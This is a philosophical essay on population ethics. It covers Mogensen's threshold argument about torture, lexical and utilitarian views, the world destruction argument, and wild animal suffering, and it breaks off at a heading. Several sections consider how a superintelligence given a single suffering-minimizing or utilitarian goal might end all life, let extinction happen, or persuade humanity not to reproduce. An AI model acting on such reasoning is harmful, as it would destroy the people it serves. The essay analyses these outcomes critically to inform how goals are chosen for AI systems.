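In a 2022 working paper, published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2024, Mogensen shows that five assumptions, each of which seems plausible, together imply the threshold view. Anyone who rejects the view therefore has to reject at least one of the assumptions. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to a story. He does not claim that we should accept the threshold view, and Rhys Southan, who wrote a summary of the paper, reports that Mogensen finds it counterintuitive.

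In this argument, every life has a level of lifetime welfare. Lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are not. A population is a count of how many people live at each level, and *X* + *Y* is populations *X* and *Y* combined. The sign ≽ means "is at least as good as" and ≻ means "is better than". Let *t* be one tortured life and *b* one slightly bad life, which is almost but not quite worth living. Three tortured lives are written 3*t*.

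| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other. | *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X* |
| Transitivity | If *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* as *Z*, then *X* is at least as good as *Z*. | If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z* |
| Separability | Adding the same people to both sides never changes the ranking. | *X* ≽ *Y* if and only if *X* + *Z* ≽ *Y* + *Z* |
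| Torture premise | Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. | For some *m* and every *n*, *nb* ≻ *mt* |
| Outweighing premise | However many good lives we add, enough slightly bad lives added with them make things worse overall. | For every *X*, and every *Y* made up of good lives, there is an *n* such that *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *nb* |

(Mogensen's own labels for the last two are CON-RRC and AO. His version of the outweighing premise covers lives at every level below zero, but the proof only needs the slightly bad ones.)

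One test of the torture premise compares ten billion people who spend long lives in unbroken agony with people whose lives contain slightly more boredom and backache than pleasure. Many would think the agony worse, however many people were in the second group. In support of the outweighing premise, Mogensen expects very many people to agree that no lives are so valuable that, for their sake, we should accept any number of others having lives not worth living. He admits that some may be less confident if those other lives fall just short of being worth living.

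### From the assumptions to the threshold

Suppose the number *m* in the torture premise is 3, so three tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The proof first shows that *one* tortured life must also be worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

Suppose one tortured life is not worse than some number of slightly bad lives. By completeness, it is then at least as good as that many slightly bad lives. Let the number be 10.

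1. *t* ≽ 10*b*, by supposition.
2. Add one tortured life to both sides. By separability, 2*t* ≽ 10*b* + *t*.
3. Go back to the supposition and add ten slightly bad lives to both sides. By separability, *t* + 10*b* ≽ 20*b*.
4. By transitivity, 2*t* ≽ 20*b*.
5. Repeat the procedure with one more tortured life on the left and ten more slightly bad lives on the right. This gives 3*t* ≽ 30*b*.

But according to the torture premise, any number of slightly bad lives is better than three tortured ones, so 30*b* ≻ 3*t*. The supposition therefore leads to a contradiction, so one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If *m* were ten billion instead of 3, the argument would take more steps but reach the same result.

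The good lives come in next. Let *X* be any population and let *Y* be a thousand splendid lives.

1. By the outweighing premise, some number of slightly bad lives is enough to make the whole addition bad. Let it be 5,000, so that *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + 5,000*b*.
2. One tortured life is worse than 5,000 slightly bad ones, so 5,000*b* ≻ *t*.
3. Add *X* and *Y* to both sides. By separability, *X* + *Y* + 5,000*b* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *t*.
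4. By transitivity, *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *t*.

On the threshold view, no number of splendid lives can make up for one tortured life. If 5,000 slightly bad lives outweigh a thousand splendid ones, and one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives, then it is better to add nobody than to add the thousand splendid lives and the tortured one. It might take far more than 5,000 slightly bad lives to outweigh a trillion splendid ones, but one tortured life would be worse than that larger number too.

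The argument relies heavily on the torture premise, which already makes torture worse than any number of lesser evils. Under the outweighing premise, happiness can't make up for the lesser evils if there are enough of them. Since torture is worse than all of them together, happiness can't make up for torture either.

Someone who holds the suffering-only view will agree with the conclusion but can't use this proof. That view adds up all suffering, so it implies that enough slightly bad lives are worse than three tortured ones, which contradicts the torture premise. Mogensen's argument therefore supports only the threshold view.

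### Leaving some populations unranked

Mogensen says he can't take seriously giving up transitivity, and he finds separability nearly as compelling. Without separability, whether a couple makes the world better by having a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. This happens if we rank populations by average welfare, because the Egyptians' welfare can affect whether a happy child raises or lowers the average.

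Completeness is easier to doubt, because some populations may be so different that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Mogensen finds this plausible, but an agent whose preferences have such gaps faces well-known paradoxes.

Dropping completeness blocks the proof. If one tortured life isn't worse than every number of slightly bad ones, we can no longer conclude that it is at least as good as some number of them, because the two could be unranked. But the second half of the proof doesn't rely on completeness, and it also works with three tortured lives in place of one. Three tortured lives are worse than 5,000 slightly bad ones, which are enough to outweigh the thousand splendid lives, so adding nobody is better than adding the splendid lives with three tortured ones. This is a weaker threshold view, on which there is some number of tortured lives that nothing can compensate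 for.

The number could be very large. Mogensen considers ten billion, the number of people in the usual statement of the torture premise. But one estimate he cites puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if fewer than one in a billion billion people were expected to be tortured.

Dropping completeness doesn't remove the problem posed by a single tortured life. Suppose that adding the thousand splendid lives and one tortured life left things at least as good as adding nobody. Adding nobody is better than adding the splendid lives with 5,000 slightly bad ones. By transitivity and separability, one tortured life would then be at least as good as 5,000 slightly bad ones, which the first half of the proof rules out. The proof needed completeness only to reach the supposition, so this refutation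 works without it. Someone who drops completeness can therefore deny that the addition makes things worse, but can't say that it makes things better or leaves them equally good. A machine that acted only when it could make things better would still have no reason to add these lives.

### The Repugnant Conclusion and its reverse

Someone who keeps completeness can reject the torture premise instead, but must then accept a result that mirrors the best-known puzzle in population ethics, Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. According to that conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit found this "very hard to accept" (Venkatesh, *Repugnance and Perfection*), and most people share his reaction. But it follows directly from adding up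 welfare. Ten billion lives at +100 add up to a trillion, and a trillion and one lives at +1 add up to slightly more.

Mulgan, in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, reverses this. On classical utilitarianism, some vast population of people whose lives are *almost* worth living would be worse than ten billion people living in excruciating agony. If each life in agony counts as −1,000,000 and each slightly bad life as −1, the larger population is worse once it exceeds ten thousand trillion people. The weighted view and the suffering-only view have the same implication, because both give every life a single number and add up the numbers.

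A small example shows why completeness leads there. Someone who rejects the torture premise has to say that three tortured lives are at least as good as some number of slightly bad ones, perhaps 30. Adding another life that isn't worth living surely makes things worse, so 30 slightly bad lives are better than 31. By transitivity, three tortured lives are better than 31 slightly bad ones. The same reasoning works for ten billion tortured lives and a larger number of slightly bad ones.

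One could avoid this by leaving the tortured lives and very large numbers of slightly bad lives unranked, but that means giving up completeness as well, and it gains little. Mogensen shows that, if the outweighing premise is true, there is still some number of tortured lives that is never at least as good to add as adding nobody, however many blissful lives are added with them. Parfit later tried to escape the original Repugnant Conclusion by saying that the populations it compares are only imprecisely comparable. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that this solution also has objectionable implications.

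Mogensen mentions that the economists and philosophers Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson can't see what is repugnant about the reverse conclusion, and he suggests that his own argument is a reason to accept it. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) accepts the original conclusion. It contends that four lines of argument lead to that conclusion, while the opposition rests on a bare intuition that several distorting factors may influence.

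Our intuition is probably distorted because nobody can picture ten thousand trillion people. When we compare them with ten billion people in agony, we probably imagine a large crowd of bored people and see that it is better than a large crowd of screaming ones. Vinding doubts that this explains the intuition away. In a reply to the objection for the Center for Reducing Suffering, he considers someone who thinks that ugly art is bad in itself, but that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of it. We wouldn't suspect that person of being unable to grasp large numbers. The comparison has some force, but ugly art and agony are bad in very different ways, which may be why no amount of ugly art seems as bad as agony. A slightly bad life may be bad for the same reason as a tortured one, because it hurts, so it is harder to see why enough slightly bad lives could never be as bad as torture.

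Raising the standard for a life worth living doesn't help either. Defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion often say that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds, but Mulgan argues that this defence can't succeed. If lives just above the standard are quite pleasant, lives just below it must be too, and it becomes even harder to believe that enough of those lower lives could be worse than ten billion people in agony.

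### Lives with two scores

Someone who accepts the torture premise can still avoid the threshold by rejecting the outweighing premise. They would then have to accept that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of slightly bad ones. This sounds callous, but a worked-out theory implies it.

Lexical total utilitarianism gives each life two scores, written (*a*, *b*). The first covers what is deep and important in a life, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second covers more trivial goods and bads. Each score is summed separately across a population. The first total has lexical priority, so the second matters only when populations tie on the first. A life barely worth living has a first score of zero and a slightly positive second score. A slightly bad life also has a first score of zero, but its second score is slightly negative.

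Suppose a splendid life scores (2, 10), a slightly bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−3, −10).

| Lives added | Total | Compared with adding nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tortured | (−3, −10) | Worse |
| 1,000,000 slightly bad | (0, −1,000,000) | Worse, but better than 1 tortured |
| 1 splendid, 1,000,000 slightly bad | (2, −999,990) | Better |
| 1 splendid, 1 tortured | (−1, 0) | Worse |
| 2 splendid, 1 tortured | (1, 10) | Better |

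The torture premise holds because slightly bad lives never lower the first total. For the same reason, no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh one splendid life, so the outweighing premise fails. Both repugnant conclusions also fail. Happiness can make up for torture because the best and worst lives both count toward the first total, which is an ordinary sum.

Under a strict dictionary ordering, the smallest advantage in the first total outweighs even an enormous loss in the second. *Totalism Without Repugnance*, by Nebel, develops a less rigid version. As Mogensen describes it, the first total decides the comparison by itself only if the advantage exceeds a set margin. Suppose the margin is 1 point, and that within it a point on the first total trades for 100 on the second. An advantage of 2 points then always wins. An advantage of half a point makes up for a deficit of less than 50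 on the second total, and with a larger deficit neither population is at least as good as the other. This version keeps trivial differences in meaning from settling every comparison, but the ordering is no longer complete.

The importance of the outweighing premise depends partly on how common slightly bad lives are. Mogensen thinks the brief lives of most wild animals could well be slightly bad. If they are, and the outweighing premise is true, there could be enough of these lives to make the world bad on balance. On the two-score theory, however, the very best human lives could outweigh all of them.

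The two-score theory shows that someone can take torture to be worse than any number of minor evils and still believe that enough happiness makes up for it. But blocking Mogensen's proof doesn't show that the threshold view is false. A defender could put a third score ahead of the other two and let only extreme suffering lower it. That would restore the threshold, because no number of splendid lives could then make up for one tortured life.

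### A scale of pains

All these lexical rankings have trouble with small differences. Ten hours of torture at an intensity of 99 would surely be worse than one hour at 100, and a hundred hours at 98 would be worse still. If the pain keeps getting slightly milder and ten times longer, with each step worse than the last, it ends as a faint itch with an intensity of 1 that lasts 10⁹⁹ hours. By transitivity, that itch is worse than the hour of torture. The same reasoning applies if the hours are spread across many people, so it can be used to compare one torture victim with a vast number of people who itch.

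Ord uses an argument of this kind against the threshold view. Anyone who accepts a threshold must reject one of the steps. If the threshold falls between 40 and 39, an hour at 40 is worse than *any* amount of time at 39, although the two feel almost the same. Mogensen's torture premise faces the same difficulty, since one could also arrange lives in small steps from tortured to slightly bad.

Good lives can form a scale as well. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley argues that lexical views imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that a great many populations are unranked. On the strict two-score theory, a life with a tiny bit of meaning is better than any number of equally pleasant lives with none.

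Gustafsson's second case has two possible outcomes. In the first, everybody has a century of pure bliss, and then one person has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the second, everybody has a century of pain just below that level. A view that gives severe pain lexical priority prefers the second outcome, no matter how many people there are, because only the first includes severe pain.

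Vinding thinks a defender could accept this if the line falls at a natural boundary. Mild discomfort may differ in kind from genuine pain, and then the second outcome contains only a century of discomfort. He adds that nearly every theory of value has a sharp boundary somewhere. A classical utilitarian, for example, thinks that one barely perceptible pain is worse than any number of neutral experiences. But neutral experiences have no disvalue to add up, whereas pain at 39 does, so the defender still has to explain why no amount of it is as bad as an hour at 40.

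The threshold view's recommendations also depend on where the line is. If the line falls between discomfort and pain, almost every life crosses it, and the view recommends nearly the same actions as the suffering-only view. If the line is at the worst torture, happiness can still outweigh ordinary pains, but the view would have a machine let billions of people suffer just short of the line for a century to prevent one second of suffering beyond it. People who hold the threshold view because they hate torture are unlikely to welcome that conclusion.

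The boundary might instead be blurred. In an essay on lexical views for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding describes several ways to reject the scale argument, and in his reply to Gustafsson he points to views with no sharp line. A person can be confident that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort without knowing where one becomes the other, just as we can tell a heap of sand from three grains without knowing how many grains make a heap.

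This is the better reply, but it has a drawback. If every pain on the scale is less bad than some longer stretch of the next milder one, transitivity implies that the worst pain is less bad than a long enough stretch of the itch. So a defender who keeps transitivity has to deny that the pattern holds at every step. To avoid drawing a sharp line, he can say that somewhere in the middle no fact settles which of two pains is worse. He then gives up completeness and accepts the gaps that Thornley warns about. A person may be able to live with such gaps, but a machine that has to choose between the two outcomes would need some further rule.

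Pain may also increase less smoothly than the numbers do. As bathwater gets hotter, it stays comfortable for a long while and then becomes painful within a few degrees. Perhaps pain itself changes just as abruptly near the top of the scale. This would justify requiring much more happiness to make up for the worst pains, but the amount would still be finite, whereas the threshold view holds that no amount is enough.

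Someone who accepts the scale argument can still think that it would take trillions of years of bliss to make up for one second of the worst agony. For humans, this is close to having a threshold, since nobody could supply that much bliss. A superintelligence that could fill whole galaxies with happy minds might be able to, so whether the amount needed was enormous or infinite would matter a great deal to its choices.

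## Would the goal require ending all life?

If relieving suffering were a superintelligence's only priority, it might have to end all life on Earth and leave whole galaxies empty when it could fill them with happy minds. Philosophers call this objection to the suffering-only view the world destruction argument.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, credits it to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius. In 1955 Hedenius raised it against his own theory, a relative of the threshold view. The first English version came three years later. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagines a ruler with a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. The argument runs roughly like this:

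1. The right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
2. If the ruler does nothing, the people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die.
3. If the ruler uses the weapon, nobody will suffer.
4. So the ruler has a duty to use it.

Smart thinks we would certainly call this act wicked, so something must be wrong with the first step. The same step makes painless murder a benefit to the victim. It might even justify a somewhat painful murder, since most people would suffer more from future toothache and illness than from a quick death.

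Smart admits that the example is fanciful. A defender of the suffering-only view could reply that a morality for human beings needn't give comfortable answers about powers no human has. That reply doesn't help someone choosing goals for a superintelligence, which might have those powers. Some writers already fear that an AI could kill everyone by accident or through badly chosen goals. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, though extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe and Torres is sceptical of such forecasts. In Smart's example, the ruler would kill everyone by following the goal as intended.

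### Going extinct and being extinct

"Wicked" might refer to the killing, or to the loss of everything that would have come afterwards. Torres separates these as Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. Torres thinks nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. The main positions disagree about whether anything else about extinction matters.

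| Position | Everyone dies in a violent catastrophe | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views: only the harms of Going Extinct count | Very bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss views: Being Extinct is a loss as well | Very bad, perhaps mostly because of the lost future | Very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist views: Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist | Very bad while it happens, but followed by an improvement | Good |

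Suppose a catastrophe kills more and more people over a week. On nearly all these views, things get worse with each death. When the last person dies, an equivalence theorist thinks the badness stops growing, a further-loss theorist thinks it jumps, and a pro-extinctionist thinks things have improved. Parfit thought this jump made the difference between 99% and 100% of humanity dying much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. The classical utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres mostly favours an equivalence view.

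The suffering-only view is pro-extinctionist because nobody suffers in an empty world, but it needn't imply that such a world is good. Torres quotes Knutsson as calling an empty world the best possible one while declining to call it good.

Most pro-extinctionists still condemn mass killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people choose not to have children. Someone can defend this position by holding that killing people against their will is wrong even if they feel nothing, but a machine concerned only with suffering could not. It would count the pain of going extinct but not the loss of life itself, and if everyone died at once, nobody would be left to grieve. It would even accept a painful extinction if the pain were less than the suffering that extinction prevented.

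### Killing everyone to replace them

Smart thinks classical utilitarianism does better here because it counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. Knutsson replies that it doesn't matter to a classical utilitarian *whose* happiness it is. If somebody could kill everyone and create new beings with a greater total of happiness minus suffering, classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this "Replacement Argument" in 1984, but according to Knutsson the academic literature has barely mentioned it since, while philosophers keep repeating the objection to negative utilitarianism. He compares five cases:

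| Case | What painlessly killing everyone would achieve | View the case counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | An end to suffering on Earth | Suffering-only |
| Paradise with Suffering | The removal of some suffering, possibly mild and brief, from a paradise | Suffering-only |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | The prevention of a future with more suffering than happiness | Classical |
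| Suboptimal Earth | New beings whose total wellbeing is greater, possibly only slightly | Classical |
| Suboptimal Paradise | The same, although the people who die were living in a paradise with no suffering | Classical |

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart claimed that a classical utilitarian would destroy the world only if, like Schopenhauer, he believed that sentient beings are mostly miserable. The last two cases show that this is false, because the people who die may be extremely happy, as long as their replacements are happier.

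Suppose that humanity, left alone, would have 1,000 units of happiness and 200 of suffering, and that its replacements would have 5,000 and 400. Classical utilitarians subtract suffering from happiness, so their total is 800 if humanity survives, 0 if everyone dies and nobody replaces them, and 4,600 with the replacements. They have to choose the replacements. Knutsson points out that a negative utilitarian would object because replacement doubles the suffering. But a machine that could replace everyone could presumably also kill them and create nobody, which would bring suffering down to zero, so the 8 billion people now alive would die under either goal.

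Classical utilitarianism might require ending all life even without the replacements. Knutsson cites two experts who scored the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave hens in cages −8 and −7, and pigs −2 and −5. If enough animals have bad enough lives, the total welfare of all sentient life could be negative. These scores are judgment calls, though, and the same two experts disagreed widely about chickens raised for meat, giving them 3 and −8.

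Knutsson goes further and finds the classical implications *more* objectionable. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder people. Killing to create extra happiness seems much harder to justify. He is right about that contrast, but his examples don't show that killing everyone would be acceptable. The injured animal is better off dead and the would-be murderer is a threat, but neither is true of most of the people the machine would kill. In Paradise with Suffering, they have wonderful lives, and killing them might prevent only a few headaches.

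His official conclusion is the more modest claim that these arguments give no one a reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. That seems correct, but if following either theory would lead a machine to kill everyone, its designers have a reason to reject both as its sole goal.

### Leaving one galaxy alone

The researcher Carl Shulman questioned the replacement cases in an online exchange with Knutsson. Shulman is not a utilitarian, though he is more sympathetic to consequentialism than most people. He thinks what people could reasonably agree to live under counts for far more here than the utilitarian case for replacing them. In his view, it would be absurdly single-minded for a machine that wanted to fill the universe with happy beings to refuse existing people even one solar system. There are billions of galaxies, so it could leave them a whole galaxy and give up only a tiny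 fraction of what it wanted.

He also thinks utilitarians have practical reasons to commit in advance not to disregard everyone else's interests, because they gain more from trade than from conflict. Knutsson replied by asking what a dictator powerful enough to ignore what others want would gain by compromising.

Shulman answered that even such a dictator might be living in a simulation designed to see how he behaves, or might one day meet a stronger civilization. But Shulman conceded that one could stipulate that neither is the case, and that the dictator would then commit atrocities. He took this as a reason for everyone else to keep such people, and such ideologies, from gaining that much power. Knutsson thought the arguments about simulations and distant civilizations were too speculative to rely on, since a new scientific discovery might undermine them.

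The parallel still holds for machines with a single goal. Leaving us a galaxy, as Shulman suggests, would sacrifice little, but a pure classical utilitarian has no reason to sacrifice even that much for something that doesn't increase total wellbeing. A machine that spares us out of respect for our wishes has a second goal, and so does a suffering-minimizer that ends life in every other galaxy but tolerates the pain in ours.

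Shulman thinks the case for keeping power away from negative utilitarians is even stronger than the case for keeping it from classical utilitarians, because on the negative view no part of anyone's life is good in itself, however much the person values it. A classical utilitarian machine would have a reason to kill us only if it had a better use for our resources or if our future would be worse than nothing, whereas a machine that cared only about suffering would have a reason as long as anyone was going to feel even minor pain. This difference is large for a weak agent but smaller for a superintelligence, which might find it easy to design beings who are happier than humans.

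### Rules against killing

One could keep the goal but forbid the machine to kill. Smart doubts that Popper's principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny would rule out killing everyone. If tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, that reason does not apply when no one is left to be miserable. And if minimizing suffering is a basic principle, he thinks it should override the other two.

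A right not to be killed protects people from the superintelligence only if the right doesn't depend on the suffering it prevents and takes precedence over relieving suffering when they conflict. Many moral philosophers accept such rights. But a superintelligence that respects them will sometimes allow suffering it could have ended, so relieving suffering is no longer its overriding aim.

A prohibition on killing would also leave open whether a superintelligence should prevent extinction from other causes. In *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp (2023) imagines an asteroid that will instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from ever evolving again. He argues that it is as reasonable to think the impact would be good overall as to think it would be bad, because perhaps no amount of happiness can make up for even an hour of the worst torture. He asks separately whether the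 only person able to deflect the asteroid should do so.

Even a utilitarian who thought the asteroid impact would be good might hesitate to let it happen. Crisp suggests part of this hesitation may be status quo bias. Suppose you could stop a new world from beginning, and it would contain billions of excruciating lives and billions of splendid ones. Anyone reluctant to let that world begin may become more willing to let the asteroid hit ours.

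A machine that was forbidden only to kill could still let the asteroid hit, prevent births, or talk people out of having children. Torres describes a superintelligence that persuades everyone that procreation is wrong, and humanity dies out over the next 120 years. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has imagined a similar machine. Equivalence theorists would probably not object if the persuasion were honest. Designers who did object would need to add a duty to rescue people and some protection for humanity's future, and each would sometimes override the goal of relieving suffering.

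It helps even less to say that the empty world is best but that nobody has a duty to create it, because, as with World A, a machine built to act on the ranking would not need such a duty.

### Autonomy as a second need

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to revise negative utilitarianism while keeping its view that happiness has no moral weight. To the frustration of the need not to suffer, he adds a second thing that is equally bad, the frustration of the need to run one's own life. When an act would reduce these frustrations for some and increase them for others, he gives no final verdict and leaves the case to a wider ethical inquiry.

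Häyry applies this to a Big Red Button that would make humankind instantly disappear. If only suffering counts, anyone who could press it would have a duty to. Under his theory there is no such duty, because humankind can choose to go on living and put up with the suffering. People who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's. He thinks that if every human freely agreed to die out, that would be rational, though still not a duty. He is more tentative about other animals. They generally try to stay alive, and he thinks we should allow for the possibility that this is an autonomous will to survive, so his theory doesn't recommend wiping them out either.

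Adding thwarted autonomy to the list of harms to minimize would not by itself stop a machine from pressing the button. Pressing it would override 8 billion people's wish to live, once each. But Häyry says that the longer humanity lasts, the more thwarted autonomy there will be, along with the pain and anguish. Over a thousand generations, far more than 8 billion people would have their wills seriously frustrated, so a machine that only added up both kinds of harm could still press the button. Two rules together prevent this: people may accept their own suffering, and conflicts go to further inquiry. Häyry calls the second rule a side constraint and admits that it takes him outside standard utilitarianism.

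Akerma, in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, objects that the second need is unnecessary. He reads Häyry as saying that the older view covers only physical pain, which is unfair, since Häyry explicitly includes anguish. His other objection is better. Suppose a suffering man is stranded alone on an island and has written in his diary that he wants to go on living. Someone kills him instantly, out of pity, and nobody ever finds out. Akerma thinks the man has not been harmed, because he is never worse off, and that going against a person's wishes matters only if it leaves some conscious being worse off. By the same reasoning, ending the human race in a millisecond would harm nobody.

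Akerma accepts that this makes killing one person in a robbery worse than instantly abolishing humanity, which he calls grotesquely counterintuitive. He says he wouldn't press the button, because he would be afraid it might fail and couldn't overcome his drive to survive. A superintelligence might have neither problem, since it could be much surer of success and wouldn't have to destroy itself.

Most people who read the diary would probably think the killer had wronged the man. If they are right, a death can be bad for someone who never notices it, and Häyry has good reason to count autonomy separately. But then relieving suffering isn't all that matters, and a machine built on his theory would have two basic concerns and a rule for when they conflict.

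### When nobody can resist

The replies so far that would save humanity all add something to the goal. The remaining replies leave the goal alone and hold that killing everyone would be a bad way to pursue it. Knutsson (2017) collects many of these in the version of his paper on his website. If only humans died, there might be more wild animals, and nobody to help them. If all life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. Humans might one day reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, or settle places that a crueller civilization would otherwise take, though they might also take suffering with them into space. Another reply is that anyone with unusual values usually does better by compromising than by fighting. Häyry adds that a failed attempt could increase suffering, so a utilitarian who knew the odds wouldn't try.

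These are good reasons for any human, but most of them weaken as the agent becomes more powerful. A nearly all-powerful machine would be unlikely to fail. It could stay behind to stop life from evolving again, and it could deal with suffering in other parts of the universe without our help. It might need people for a while, but that would only delay the killing. It also wouldn't need to compromise with anyone on Earth.

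Some utilitarians appeal to character instead. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that people usually do the most good by acquiring firm dispositions, such as a refusal to kill, rather than by calculating each time. Knutsson replies that killing everyone could still be the right act by the utilitarian standard, even for someone whose good character prevents it. He adds that one would expect utilitarianism to recommend calculating when the stakes are this large. The case for firm dispositions is even weaker for a superintelligence, since people need them partly because they calculate badly.

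One practical reason for the machine to spare weaker beings doesn't depend on how strong it is compared with us. The universe may contain many similar agents in similar situations, some with goals the machine opposes. If it kills the weaker beings around it, that is some evidence that the others will do the same in pursuit of their own goals, and some theories of rational choice say it should take this into account. With enough such agents, the effect could be large. Shulman's arguments about simulations and stronger civilizations are similar. But all these reasons rest on guesses about distant beings, and none would apply to a machine that came to believe it was alone.

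A nearly all-powerful machine with no other priority would probably have to end all life, unless it could get rid of suffering just as reliably in some other way, for example by redesigning living things so that they never suffer. If that worked completely, a living world would contain no more suffering than an empty one, and the machine would have no reason to kill anyone. With lexical priority, it would even have a reason to keep them alive.

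But a machine that can't be certain of the future has to compare *expected* suffering. Suppose it estimates a one in a billion chance that its redesigned creatures will ever feel pain, and a one in a trillion chance that pain will ever arise in an empty world it guards. If the amount of pain would be the same in either case, the empty world has less expected suffering, so the machine would choose it no matter how happy everyone in the living world would be.

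## What would the goal ask for animals, digital minds and others still to come?

A machine that tried to redesign life instead of ending it would have to know which beings can suffer. The formula −*S* adds up suffering regardless of who feels it, so a hen's pain counts as much as equal pain in a person. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls the underlying assumption the principle of pathocentrism, which holds that all and only sentient beings have moral standing.

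Humans would be a small minority of the beings the machine had to help. Metzinger cites an estimate that about 108 billion people have ever lived. In 2012 alone, people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food, not counting fish, according to United Nations livestock statistics cited in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017).

Wild animals are far more numerous and much harder to count. A commonly repeated figure is that ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any one time, but this is mostly a guess. It is also unclear how many of them can feel anything. Sotala and Gloor mention a committee of the US National Research Council that thought at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of pain, which includes fish but leaves the question open for insects. If insects feel nothing, they add nothing to the total, but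 if each suffers a millionth as much as a person, ten quintillion of them suffer as much as ten trillion people, over a thousand times the present human population.

Watching what animals do doesn't settle whether things can go well or badly for them. Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, describes how a goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest with her bill. This looks deliberate, but geese also retrieve ping-pong balls and beer bottles, and if someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose continues the rolling motion without it. Some biologists conclude that the behaviour is mindless. Ng thinks this is too quick, because much human behaviour is also hard-wired and humans are certainly conscious. He adds that perception alone isn't enough for welfare, since a creature might sense colours, or being squeezed, without any of it feeling good or bad.

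### Most wild animals die young

The economist Ng proposed welfare biology, the study of how well animals' lives go for them. If we plot an animal's feelings over time, its welfare is the area above the neutral line minus the area below it. Ng suspected that the result is negative for most wild animals, because most of them die before they can breed. In a stable population of fish, an average of two offspring per pair survive to replace their parents, so if a mother lays a million eggs, nearly all her offspring die before breeding.

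Ng backed this up with a model of how feelings evolve, which Groff and Ng (2019) revisit in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* In the model, success feels good and failure feels bad, and natural selection favours a wide gap between the two because it motivates the animal. But feelings use biological resources, which are limited. Suppose nine animals fail to breed for each one that succeeds. Suffering of a given intensity then uses nine times as many resources as enjoyment of the same intensity, because nine animals feel it. Selection should therefore make the suffering from each failure less intense than the enjoyment from each success. But because there are nine times as many failures, total suffering could still be either greater or less than total enjoyment.

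Ng originally concluded that suffering would probably be greater. Groff and Ng found an error in the model, and without it that conclusion no longer follows. They illustrate the corrected version with logarithms, so that each extra bit of cost buys less extra feeling. Let *n* be the number of failures per success, *M* the average budget per animal, and *α* a measure of how much feeling a given cost buys. Their equations then simplify to:

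- enjoyment of each animal that breeds = ln *K*
- suffering of each animal that fails = ln(*K*/*n*)
- where *K* = (*n* + 1)(*αM* + 1)/2

With *n* at 9, the balance depends on *αM*, which is higher for animals with stronger feelings.

| | Weaker feelings (*αM* = 1) | Stronger feelings (*αM* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the one that breeds | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Suffering of each one that fails | 0.11 | 0.80 |
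| Suffering of all nine | 0.95 | 7.19 |
| Average balance per animal | +0.14 | −0.42 |

If only one animal failed for each that bred, enjoyment and suffering would cancel out exactly in both columns. Raising the number of failures per breeding animal from one to nine therefore makes the average life better in the first column and worse in the second. Groff and Ng found the improvement surprising, since one would expect that more early deaths would always make things worse.

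The correction also weakens later work that relies on Ng's 1995 paper. In *How much do wild animals suffer*, a post about the paper he published as Groff, Freitas-Groff (2019) points out that many writings on wild animals cite Ng's paper, and often cite several sources that all rely on it. He says the earlier work needs another look, but doesn't claim that enjoyment is greater than suffering.

The model is also crude. In it, animals that fail to breed only suffer, and those that breed experience only enjoyment. Those who think wild lives often go well can point out that a fox that dies childless at three may have spent much of its life playing, eating and lying in the sun, and that a fish larva eaten within hours may never have felt anything. But an animal that breeds may also go hungry, carry parasites and die painfully. Only studies of actual animals could settle how often each of these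 happens, and Groff and Ng make suggestions for such studies.

The answer matters enormously to a classical utilitarian, who would consider wild nature worth keeping at an average of +0.14 and a disaster at −0.42. On the suffering-only view it makes no difference, because even in the first column the nine animals that fail suffer a total of 0.95 units, and this view gives no weight to the parent's 2.30 units of enjoyment. A machine with this goal would have to intervene in nature even if almost every wild animal had a good life.

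### Minds that can be copied

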